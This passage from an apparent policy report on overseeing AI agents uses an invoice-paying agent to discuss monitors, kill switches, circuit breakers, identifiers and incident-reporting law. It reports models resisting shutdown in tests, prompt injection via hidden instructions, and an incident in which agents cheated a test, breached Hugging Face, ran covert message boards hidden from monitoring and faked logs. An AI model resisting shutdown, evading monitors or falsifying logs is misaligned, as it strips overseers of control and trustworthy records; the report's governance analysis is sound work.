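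| Monitor | Wrong payments missed a day | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% caught, 3% false alarms | 0.4 | 12 | 1 in 8 |
| Anthropic's first stage only | 0.13 | 34 | 1 in 19 |
| Anthropic's full system | 0.34 | 1.6 | 1 in 2 |
| Rates from BestHub's hard test | 1.6 | 79 | 1 in 200 |

With the first monitor, the clerk has 13 or 14 alerts to review a day. At two minutes each, this takes 27 minutes and costs $18, compared with 13.3 hours for reviewing every payment. If the clerk recognises every real error the monitor flags and the company recovers no misdirected money, the expected loss falls from $4,000 a day to $800. If she recognises only half of the flagged errors, an average of 1.2 wrong payments still go out each day. She has more reason to look closely at the alerts, because one in eight is a real error, compared with one payment in 200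 when she reviews everything.

A clerk who decides on flagged payments acts as an approver, so the agent is effectively at Level 4 for those payments. At Level 5, the monitor would have to block payments itself, and about 12 correct bills a day would go unpaid until someone dealt with them outside the agent.

### Privacy

When an agent does much of a person's work, its log also records much of what that person does. The invoice agent's full log would contain suppliers' bank details and show which employee approved what and how quickly. Chan and colleagues point out that agents may be easier to watch than people, because agents' activity passes through a few deployers. A government or deployer could abuse this access to spy on people's private lives. Shavit and colleagues add that people may censor themselves if they don't know how a deployer will use the information, even when the monitoring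 is meant to help them.

One reply is to collect less information about low-risk agents. Another is to limit what each person can see. Chan and colleagues distinguish how detailed the records are from how many of them someone can access. Records can be aggregated into statistics, stripped of names, or left identifiable. A person may have access to all of them, only those that match an approved search, or only particular records after giving a compelling reason.

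The manufacturer could let its managers see monthly error rates, give an auditor payment records without employees' names, and open the full record of a payment only when someone disputes it. Aggregated data protects privacy best but cannot reveal who caused a particular loss, so an investigator will sometimes need names. Chan and colleagues suggest that an outside adjudicator could approve such requests. They also note that the US futures regulator already collects identifying information about large traders to combine each trader's activity across several brokers.

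Chan and colleagues also raise the possibility of data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide how others may use the data, but they don't work out how one would run. A trust could prevent a deployer from using its logs for unrelated purposes. It would still need to be independent enough to refuse powerful companies and governments, and to respond quickly after an accident.

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues that governments should connect information about how people use AI with reports of harm. It suggests that users could donate their data, or that researchers could analyse it in ways that preserve privacy. Donated data could help show what agents commonly do, but people who use agents for fraud are unlikely to donate theirs.

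### Agents that users run themselves

Monitoring and logging are easiest when a deployer runs the agent, because the deployer can already see the agent's inputs and outputs. A user can avoid the deployer by downloading a model and running an agent on rented or privately owned computers. If the manufacturer did this, no outside company would have to monitor the agent or keep its log. A criminal might do the same to avoid oversight.

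Chan and colleagues propose that compute providers fill part of the gap. If a provider notices a customer running a very large number of agents, it could ask for proof that the customer monitors them or keeps logs. Large deployments are the easiest to notice and could do the most damage. But an agent that pays 400 bills a day, moving $800,000, needs little computing power and would not stand out. The proposal also fails when people use their own hardware. Stein and colleagues note that a model on a rented server still has a host that processes its data, whereas private machines would spread the information among many small operators.

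A few compute providers dominate the market, so Chan and colleagues warn that monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. Poor security at one provider could also expose sensitive data about many customers. The case for monitoring is therefore stronger for very large deployments than for all customers.

The companies whose tools an agent uses may be better placed to oversee small deployments. A bank sees every payment, wherever the agent runs, and could refuse agents that lack an identifier from a trusted deployer. An agent could still avoid this check by using the bank's website as a person would. Strict conditions on access could also push users towards a few approved deployers, including ones with intrusive logging. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the conditions to high-risk services, or starting with voluntary standards and free software that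 lets people who run their own agents comply.

### Legal duties to keep logs

Rules on record-keeping long predate AI agents. Chan and colleagues cite American regulations on brokers' records and aircraft flight recorders. The European Union's AI Act also requires record-keeping for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that depends mainly on a system's use. The Act lists screening job applicants as a high-risk use, but not paying a company's bills.

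The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. The article specifies minimum contents, such as the time of each use and the people who verified the result, only for certain biometric systems that identify people at a distance. The provider of a hiring agent would have to decide for itself which events are relevant.

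The Act uses some words differently from the proposals above. Its "provider" is the company that puts the system on the market, and its "deployer" is the organisation that uses it. If the invoice agent were high-risk, the software firm would be the provider and the manufacturer the deployer. The table lists the provider's duties, taken from the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the deployer's duty under the original Act, as described by aai-institute.

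| Who keeps the record | What | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Automatic logs under its control | Six months |
| Deployer | Automatic logs | Six months |
| Provider | Technical documentation | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into use |

Other laws, especially data protection law, can change the retention period for logs, and some uses may call for more than six months. Financial institutions that act as providers keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. An authority that gives reasons can ask a provider for access to logs, but the provider has to hand over only those it controls. If a customer keeps the logs on its own servers, the authority may have to get them from the customer.

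These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards for complying were late, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

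Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A hiring agent that a private company starts using in November 2027 could therefore run for years without the Act requiring anyone to keep its logs. Replacing the agent's model might count as a significant change and end the exemption.

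Tax and accounting rules will usually require the manufacturer to keep payment records, but they may not cover the agent's reasoning or the output of its tools. Six months would be too short a time to keep these, because an auditor who examines the accounts once a year could find a duplicate payment eleven months after the agent made it, when the records that explain the mistake would be gone.

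## Interrupting and shutting down an agent

When a clerk or a monitor notices an agent doing damage, someone has to be able to stop it. Interruptibility is the ability to halt an agent, or one kind of action it takes, at any time. Shavit and colleagues call it a crude but critical backstop and suggest requiring deployers to make sure a user can always shut an agent down gracefully, without leaving a mess behind.

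Staufer and colleagues examined 30 agents and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four agents that could run on their own had none. Some business platforms let a customer stop all of its agents at once but not individual agents.

### Stopping one action or the whole agent

Often only one kind of action needs to stop. If the manufacturer revokes the invoice agent's bank credentials, the agent can no longer pay anyone but can still match bills and draft payments. A clerk is likely to use this partial stop sooner than a full shutdown, because a false alarm interrupts less work.

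*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines interruptibility more broadly, as the ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions. It describes a "containment ladder" from IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, which starts by limiting how often an agent can use its tools and ends with a kill switch from which the agent cannot recover. The deployer decides in advance which signs of trouble justify each step. For the invoice agent, the ladder might look like this.

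| Step | Effect | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | One payment every five minutes | Far more bills arrive than usual |
| Block one action | No payments to new accounts | A supplier's new bank details look wrong |
| Isolate | No bank access, but drafting continues | Several payments have gone to the wrong account |
| Shut down | The program ends and its credentials stop working | An attacker has taken over the agent |

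### Half-finished work

Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause problems. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that is arranging a meeting for five people and has sent two invitations when its user shuts it down. Two people now expect a meeting that the other three know nothing about. They propose that the agent prepare a fallback before it starts, such as a script that tells anyone already invited that the agent has stopped and the meeting may not happen. The fallback also helps if the agent crashes or loses its internet connection.

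The worst moment to stop the invoice agent is after it has paid a bill but before it has recorded the payment. The bill still looks unpaid, so a clerk or the restarted agent may pay it again. To prevent this, the agent could mark each bill "payment started" before contacting the bank, and after any stop, a separate program could compare the marked bills with the bank's records.

An agent's actions can sometimes be undone. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a rollback that returns the agent to an earlier saved state and takes a compensating action for each outside effect. Cancelling an invitation largely makes up for having sent it. For a wrong payment, the compensating action is a request to return the money, which may fail. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that rollbacks may be impossible for agents that take irreversible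 actions.

Fallbacks also become harder to prepare as tasks get longer. Shavit and colleagues expect that some fallbacks would need a second agent to carry them out, and that agent would need a stop control too.

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state". Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, points out that the Act neither defines a safe state nor explains how to reach one. A deployer can write its own definition. The invoice agent might be in a safe state when no payment is waiting at the bank, the ledger shows every payment made, and a clerk has a list of the bills still due.

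### Stopping sub-agents

A deployer that stops an agent also has to stop every sub-agent, or they may continue the work. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent, so a deployer might not know which sub-agents it still had to stop.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes one solution, in which revoking an agent's authority also cancels every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents. If the invoice agent had given three sub-agents temporary access to the bank, the manufacturer could cut off all four at once without having to find them. This would not stop a sub-agent that had its own account with another service. The deployer should therefore prevent the agent from opening accounts, and should issue credentials that expire within hours unless someone renews them.

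### Agents that resist, and agents that obey anyone

Shavit and colleagues say that an agent should not be able to block or tamper with a user's attempt to shut it down. They also suggest that developers or deployers give the agent the primary goal of shutting down gracefully when asked, ahead of its assigned task. In tests from 2025 and 2026, several of which Perez reviews, some models resisted shutdown, at rates that varied widely by model and situation. A deployer therefore shouldn't use a stop control that depends on the model's cooperation.

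Perez points out that a stop can work without the model's cooperation, because ordinary software carries out the model's requests. If the manufacturer revokes the agent's bank credentials, the agent cannot pay a bill, whatever its model writes. This protection fails if the agent can change the software or issue itself new credentials. Bengio and colleagues report that Singapore's IMDA therefore recommends running kill switches on a separate system that the agent cannot alter.

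The deployer should also rehearse stopping the agent mid-task. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to test how the model responds, by inserting a shutdown request at a chosen point in a recording of an agent's work. A full rehearsal would also check that the agent's credentials stop working and the fallback runs.

Some agents have the opposite problem and obey stop commands from anyone. Perez recounts a case from *Agents of Chaos* in which a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and transfer its administrative privileges to him. The system should therefore check who is giving a stop command and whether that person has the authority. These checks can be lighter for stops that do little harm. Most bills can wait a day, so the manufacturer could let any clerk pause payments but allow only two named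 managers to restart the agent or delete its data.

### Who else can hold a switch

A user may be unable or unwilling to stop a harmful agent. Shavit and colleagues therefore suggest that the deployer and the data centre operator or chip owner should also be able to stop it. If they could have stopped significant ongoing harm and did not, they might be partly responsible. To use this power well, they would need to know roughly what agents they are running, which raises the privacy problems already described.

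Perez identifies six places where someone can halt an agent, from the model to the power supply, and finds that none reliably stops everything. The table applies these places to the invoice agent and adds the bank.

| Who acts | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The agent's access to the bank | Its other work, and payments the bank has already accepted |
| Software firm | The program that runs the agent | Accepted payments, and any copy of the program elsewhere |
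| Model company | New output from the model | The program, and requests the model has already made |
| Data centre or chip owner | The computers it controls | Copies on other computers, and accepted payments |
| Bank | Payments from the company's account | Everything else the agent does |

The order of the steps also matters, because cutting the power first could destroy the logs that show which payments were wrong. Perez recommends a binding plan, made before deployment, that covers every party whose help would be needed to stop the agent. The manufacturer's plan might be to call the bank first, then have the software firm save the logs and end the program.

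It is less clear when an outsider should be able to demand a stop, and Shavit and colleagues leave this open. Chan and colleagues give the example of a regulator that traces a financial scam to an agent and asks its deployer to investigate or shut it down. A contract could also create such a right. For example, the manufacturer could promise to pause payments to any supplier that reports a stolen account. It is reasonable to require much stronger evidence to shut down the whole agent, because that would delay payments to every other supplier.

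The law provides few such powers. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Under the EU's rules for high-risk systems, a deployer must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, but no public authority can operate the system's stop control. Vietnam's law lets authorities require a temporary suspension after a serious incident. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order large AI developers to restrict or shut down a system after certain incidents, but it would probably not apply to a firm as small as the invoice agent's deployer.

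### Circuit breakers and the cost of delay

A circuit breaker stops an agent automatically when some measurement crosses a threshold. Shavit and colleagues compare it to the rules that halt stock trading after prices fall steeply. They suggest that a sudden influx of new jobs from unknown accounts could trigger a circuit breaker.

The invoice agent makes a payment every 20 seconds, so it finishes the day's 400 bills in a little over two hours. Suppose an attacker gets past the other checks and redirects every payment to one new account. A clerk sees an alert but needs ten minutes to reach a manager who can stop the agent. In that time, the agent makes 30 payments totaling $60,000. A breaker that trips after five payments to a new account would stop the agent in under two minutes and limit the loss to $10,000.

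| What stops the agent | Wrong payments | Loss before any recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Breaker after five payments | 5 | $10,000 |
| A person after ten minutes | 30 | $60,000 |
| A person after an hour | 180 | $360,000 |
| Nothing that day | 400 | $800,000 |

The daily spending limit of $1 million suggested earlier would not help, because the agent would run out of bills before reaching it.

A lower threshold would reduce the loss but cause more false alarms. A breaker that tripped after one payment would limit the loss to $2,000, but about 12 bills a day have a new payee or changed bank details, and someone would have to restart the agent after each one. An attacker could avoid the five-payment breaker by sending no more than four payments to each of several accounts. A second breaker could count payments to all new accounts together. If it tripped at 20 a day, well above the usual 12, it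 would limit the loss to $40,000.

A breaker can stop an agent at any hour without delay, but it responds only to what its designers chose to measure. A person can recognise a fraud that no threshold covers, or realise that a large new supplier explains a burst of payments. But people do not always use the controls they have. Perez analysed 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in 972 of them. In 340 of those 972, a way to stop it was available. It therefore makes sense for a breaker to pause the agent and for a person to decide whether it can resume.

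### When stopping does harm

Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that shutting down a malfunctioning agent could do more harm than leaving it on if the agent is helping in a life-threatening emergency. They say that making shutdown an agent's primary goal may be infeasible in such cases. It is better to have a person or a simpler system ready to take over, and to block only the faulty actions until they do, than to let the agent decide whether to obey. For example, a hospital could stop an agent from changing doses but let it keep raising alarms.

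An agent can also become too important to switch off. Shavit and colleagues compare this to the banking system or the electric grid, which nobody could shut down without enormous harm. It can also happen on a small scale. If the manufacturer dismissed its clerks after two years of smooth operation and paying a bill by hand took five minutes, a day's bills would take 33 hours, more than four full-time clerks could do in a day. The managers might then leave a faulty agent running because they had no other way to pay suppliers. To avoid this, the company could keep a few trained staff, list the bills that cannot wait, and pay bills by hand one day each quarter.

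Shavit and colleagues also propose deciding in advance how far developers, deployers and users will be accountable for harm an agent causes after they lose control of it. This would give them a reason to keep the agent under their control, though a company that expected to go bankrupt might not care.

The power to stop agents can be abused. A government could use it against a critic, or a cloud company against a competitor. Shavit and colleagues ask what restrictions would prevent its use against harmless or low-stakes agents, and Chan and colleagues suggest letting users request human review when someone blocks their agent. Perez proposes that emergency orders name the activity to be stopped, give reasons, expire quickly unless renewed, and set conditions for resuming. People affected by an order should also get a prompt review.

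A well-intentioned stop can affect far more people than necessary. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Full access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. A business whose invoice agent depended on one of those models would have had to switch models or pay its bills by hand.

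### What higher levels should add

An agent needs a stop control at every autonomy level. Even the observer at Feng and colleagues' Level 5 has an off-switch, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, includes mandatory kill switches in its proposed tiers. The presence of a stop control is therefore little evidence that a deployer has added protection to match its agent's autonomy. As autonomy rises, the control should depend less on someone noticing a problem and acting in time.

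| Autonomy level | What the invoice agent's deployer should add |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A cancel button; the clerk finishes the work herself |
| 3 | Separate stops for each kind of action, and a list of unfinished bills |
| 4 | Circuit breakers, and a manager on call whenever the agent runs |
| 5 | A second party with a switch, regular rehearsals, and staff who can take over |

Perez's incident data give this approach some support. Someone stopped the system in 32% of agentic incidents, compared with 18% of non-agentic ones. In 35 agentic incidents, a stop would have been possible if someone had provided for it, and in 30 of those the missing element was technical rather than legal. This suggests that deployers need to build the controls before an incident happens. The evidence is limited because most of the 30 cases involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents. Perez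 also cautions that the autonomy ratings were among the less reliable parts of the data.

How quickly an agent must be stopped depends more on what it can affect than on its autonomy. If the invoice agent only drafted payments, a clerk could switch it off the next morning and lose nothing, even at Level 5. A rule could therefore cap the loss between the agent's first wrong action and the halt at, say, $10,000, instead of just requiring a kill switch. An inspector could check this by redirecting test payments to a new account and counting how many the agent made before it stopped.

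## Identifying agents and reporting incidents

A supplier that loses money to an agent may not know that an agent was involved or whom to contact. An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's outputs or requests that shows they came from an agent, and sometimes which one. It can help a victim or an investigator find the people responsible.

### Designing an identifier

A designer has to decide which outputs will carry the identifier, and how. According to Chan and colleagues, the method depends on the output's format. An image can carry a watermark, though a determined user may remove it easily. A request to another company's software can carry a header, a short piece of text sent with it. The designer could mark only significant outputs, such as purchases or requests for large amounts of computing power. The invoice agent's deployer might mark payments and emails to suppliers, but not searches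 of the purchase records, which no outsider sees.

Another choice is who can see the identifier. For a payment, this could be the bank, the supplier, the company that runs the payment software, or all of them. Other agents may need to see it too, and a monitor that looks for collusion needs data on which agents dealt with one another. But if the identifier is widely visible, a fraudster could learn that an agent reads a company's bills and write hidden instructions for it.

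The identifier can also point to one agent or show only that some agent was involved. A general identifier is enough for a rule that agents must tell people they aren't human, or for statistics on how often agents work in high-risk settings. It's much less useful after a fraud, when an investigator needs to find one agent among thousands. A unique identifier has to be hard to copy, so Chan and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods like those that prove which software a computer is running.

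None of this helps if the agent uses a person's account. If the invoice agent logs in to the bank as the clerk, the bank's records show only the clerk, and nobody can tell which payments she made herself, so the agent should have its own account. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which collected the views of 23 experts on reporting attacks on agents, says reports should show whether an agent acted with a particular user's permissions or under a separate identity.

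### Agent cards

Shavit and colleagues compare a unique identifier for an agent to a business registration, which lets anyone dealing with a company find out who is legally behind it. The identifier would contain information about the agent's user and others who may be accountable. A company usually lasts for years, but a deployer may start thousands of agents in a day, some for only a few minutes, so registering agents would have to be automatic.

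Chan and colleagues call the information attached to an identifier an "agent card". The invoice agent's card might look like this.

| Subject | Possible entries |
|---|---|
| The underlying system | The model and its version, test results, earlier incidents |
| This particular agent | Its goal, its tools, and its permission to pay known suppliers up to $4,000 |
| The parties | The manufacturer, the software firm, the model company and the compute provider |

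Shavit and colleagues suggest that an agent's identifying information also include any certifications the model has received, and possibly the data centre and chip the agent runs on, so that someone could shut it down. A deployer could also list the agent's autonomy level, which would let a bank apply stricter checks to agents that nobody supervises.

As with activity logs, the right amount of detail depends on the risk of the activity. For example, the bank needs to know the agent's payment limit but has little need for the manufacturer's purchasing plans.

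### Following a complaint of fraud

Suppose a criminal uses an agent from another software firm to send false bills, and the manufacturer's invoice agent pays one for $3,000. An identifier would help a regulator trace the scam to the deployer of the agent that sent the bill, as in Chan and colleagues' example.

1. The real supplier says it never sent the bill. The manufacturer complains to the regulator and attaches the email, including its identifier.
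2. The regulator uses the identifier to find the agent card, which names the deployer.
3. The regulator asks the deployer to investigate. The deployer's log shows that the agent sent similar bills to 60 other companies.
4. The deployer stops the agent and, if the law allows, tells the regulator who the user is. The regulator can then warn the other companies and pursue the user.

If an identifier showed only that some agent had sent a bill, a regulator would have to ask every deployer to search its logs. Even a unique identifier may not help the regulator find the user if the deployer never checked the user's name or is in a country where the regulator has no power.

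### Spoofing and anonymity

The criminal in this example would have good reason to fake an identifier or leave it out. Shavit and colleagues expect strong pressure to spoof any such system, as there already is to spoof identity checks in finance.

One defence is to have an independent body vouch for identifiers, as certificate authorities do for websites. Chan and colleagues mention Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free website certificates automatically, as a possible inspiration. But a basic website certificate shows only that its holder controls the web address, so fraudsters can get one for their own sites. A bank would therefore need evidence of who the user is as well as a valid certificate.

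An agent that poses as a human is harder to deal with. Tests that ask visitors to solve a puzzle work less well as agents improve. Services could require proof of a human identity for high-risk actions, but an agent might use forged or stolen documents. Chan and colleagues suggest looking for ways people could prove they are human without revealing who they are.

Shavit and colleagues would keep identification optional in many circumstances, to limit surveillance of how people use AI. Third parties could demand identification before high-stakes interactions, such as those involving money or private data. Someone could then ask an agent about an embarrassing illness anonymously, but could not anonymously have it withdraw all the money from a bank account. Identifiers offer little protection to people who never deal with the agent directly, such as the victims of a hacker who used an agent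 to write an attack. Authorities may still be able to trace the user through a bank account the agent pays into.

Technical standards for this were unsettled in September 2026. Pustozerova and colleagues list several protocols under development for communication between agents, including work at the standards bodies Ecma and the Internet Engineering Task Force, but say that their exact content and requirements are still undefined. The problem of tracking authority when one agent delegates to another is also unsolved. For now, a deployer can identify its agent to a bank that agrees to recognise the identifier, but can't assume that other companies will understand it.

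### What counts as an incident

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the OECD's definitions of AI incidents and hazards. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

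It is an incident if the invoice agent sends $3,000 to a fraudster. If the clerk cancels the payment overnight, it is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Both may result from the same flaw, so the company can learn as much from the near miss without losing $3,000.

Taken literally, the OECD's definition covers every wrong payment the agent makes, which at two a day is about 500 in a year of 250 working days. An authority would learn little from 500 separate reports by one company, so a reporting rule needs a threshold. But a threshold based only on losses would exclude every near miss. A rule could instead require individual reports of large losses and new kinds of failure, and a yearly count of everything else.

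### From discovery to investigation

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* divides the company's response to critical safety incidents into detection and triage, then investigation, mitigation and response, and finally external reporting. In practice these stages overlap, because the legal deadline for reporting may fall before the investigation ends.

The clerk, a monitor or an angry supplier might notice the problem with the invoice agent. The manufacturer would pause payments, save the logs and tell the software firm. The software firm would check whether other customers' agents had the same fault, and contact the model company if the model seemed to be the cause. Whoever had a legal duty to report would then send the authority what they knew and add the rest later.

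Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report name the exact versions of the model and system, describe the tools the agent could use, and include the relevant parts of its activity log with sensitive details removed. Developers and deployers should keep the complete logs in case investigators need them, and keep them longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when agents help with financial decisions.

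An incident report should help an investigator distinguish three kinds of cause. Suppose the invoice agent obeyed an instruction hidden in a bill. The hidden instruction is a contextual factor, the lack of a filter to catch it is a system factor, and treating the supplier's text as a command is what Ezell and colleagues call a cognitive error. Each suggests a different fix, such as blocking the sender, adding a filter or retraining the model.

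Public information often lacks the detail needed for this kind of analysis. In 2025, researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could describe the attack from public advisories, but could not tell whether Copilot had misidentified the email's hidden commands as its user's or had identified them correctly and followed them anyway.

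Pustozerova and colleagues would also have incident reports include the agent's autonomy, both as designed and as it was during the incident. The report on the invoice agent might include its designed level, Level 4, and the fact that the clerk approved the payment in two seconds, as she did with almost every payment. An investigator would then know that the agent was in effect running at Level 5.

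Reporting incidents also creates risks. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker could provoke an incident to make a company disclose its secrets, and that a compromised agent could alter its logs. Fear of exposure also discourages reporting. Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation, which has both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Its rules require identifying details to be removed and protect those who report incidents from punishment.

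### Duties now in law

In the European Union, California and New York, the main AI-specific reporting duties all apply to companies that build AI models or systems.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Usual deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
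| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, mostly to national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Applies since August 2026, but the rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of very large models, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
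| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of very large models, to the state | 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, identified mainly by the computing power used to train them. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets more exact deadlines. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes.

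Article 73 will matter more to companies whose agents do high-risk work, such as screening job applicants. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that harm triggers the duty to report, so a company wouldn't have to report an attacker taking over its hiring agent under Article 73 if no harm followed. But the harm can be indirect. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance makes a wrong medical analysis reportable even if it causes harm only after a clinician acts on it. A person's approval therefore doesn't remove the duty.

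SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* also mentions a revenue threshold of $500 million, but the statute's text, which CounselStack reproduces, requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents too. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

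The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, lists three kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes such risks as ones that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
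- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.

The statute also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

These duties depend on the size or type of the model, the system's use, and the harm or danger, not on the agent's level of autonomy. SB 53's provisions on loss of control and deception come closest to covering autonomy, but they concern what a model does rather than how much freedom its deployer gives it. If the invoice agent sent a whole day's $800,000 to a thief, neither the manufacturer nor the software firm would have to report it under these laws. The model company might have to under Article 55, if its model was covered and the loss counted as serious harm to property.

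### The Hugging Face breach

The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 shows how much these laws leave out. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from start to finish. The system gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible, as ITPro reported.

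Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, summarises OpenAI's later account of how the agents cooperated to cheat on their test. They turned an internal system for distributing software into a message board, where one agent could post a working attack for others to use. OpenAI's monitoring missed the board, but an unrelated outage revealed it about two months later. OpenAI removed it, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. About 1,200 agents found a message board and 700 joined the attack, according to the news site Mission Local, which cites a report by METR. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

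California did not require a report. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's emergency office said the breach "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured. The provision on deception is the closest match because logs were faked, but it requires evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk. LawAI, a legal research organisation, also concludes that state laws arguably did not require disclosure, and that a mandatory report would have needed very little information.

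The EU's rules probably didn't apply either. Küsters notes that the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and that the duty in Article 55 covers models already on the market. This argument would be weaker if any of the models had already been released, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have been, since OpenAI's statement named it separately from "an even more capable pre-release model". New York's law was not yet in effect. Ordinary data-breach law may have required Hugging Face to notify people whose data the agents reached, but the same duty would have applied if the intruder had been human.

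The public therefore learned about the breach largely because two companies chose to disclose it. Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three other organisations. On 16 September, OpenAI published a voluntary system for disclosing misaligned behaviour, along with six reports, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

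The breach also led to pressure for stricter rules. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). On 18 November, his office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

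OpenAI did file a report with the European Commission about another incident. Its agents had taken over an unused German wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. The Next Web notes that outside researchers discovered this, and that the Commission would not say when OpenAI filed its report. It is also unclear which rule required a report, since nobody had shown measurable harm. The Commission stressed that reports must be precise about corrective measures and said it remained in contact with OpenAI.

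### Making reporting depend on autonomy

Proposals that link reporting to autonomy tend to be vague. The TrustX framework suggests reports to regulators for its Tier 3, but that tier also includes many closely supervised agents, so the link to autonomy is loose. Pustozerova and colleagues want reports to state an agent's autonomy, but they don't specify how to document it or propose a shorter deadline for more autonomous agents. Ezell and colleagues would store some logs longer depending on the agent's task, tools and information.

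Reporting deadlines could reasonably be shorter when nobody reviews an agent's actions. In 15 days the invoice agent makes 6,000 payments worth $12 million. The manufacturer can pause its own agent as soon as it finds a fault, but if the software firm's other 299 customers use the agent at the same rate, their agents would make about 1.8 million payments before a report was due. Clerks who approve each payment might catch some of the errors. If nobody reviews the payments, a warning within 24 hours could prevent much larger losses.

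A rule could require a short first notice within 24 hours if no person had to approve the faulty action, and a full report within 15 days in every case. The first deadline should depend on the agent's actual autonomy, so that a deployer could not gain time by employing a clerk who approves everything. However, early notices will contain more mistakes, and small companies may struggle to prepare them.

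Near misses need a narrower rule. A monitor that stops 1.6 wrong payments a day would produce about 400 near misses a year, nearly all routine. A more useful rule would require reports only when an unsupervised agent gets around one of its limits, for example by reaching a bank account it had no permission to use. That rule would have covered the Hugging Face breach whether or not anyone was harmed.

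Even a short reporting deadline has little effect if it runs only from when the company discovers the problem. OpenAI's agents used their message board for about two months before anyone noticed, and a 24-hour deadline would not have shortened that. For an agent that works unsupervised, a reporting rule should also set how often someone must check for incidents. The manufacturer could compare its payments with the bank's records and suppliers' statements every day, and report as soon as it finds a mismatch it cannot explain.

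## Liability and insurance for agents

Insurance affects how a company runs an agent only if the company would otherwise have to pay for the harm. If the invoice agent sends $2,000 to the wrong account, the manufacturer loses its own money, so it has a reason to prevent the mistake. But if the agent leaves a small supplier unpaid and the supplier cannot pay its staff, the manufacturer loses nothing unless the law or a contract makes it liable. Without that liability, it has no reason to insure against the supplier's loss, and no insurer has a reason to ask how it supervises the agent.

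### Who should pay

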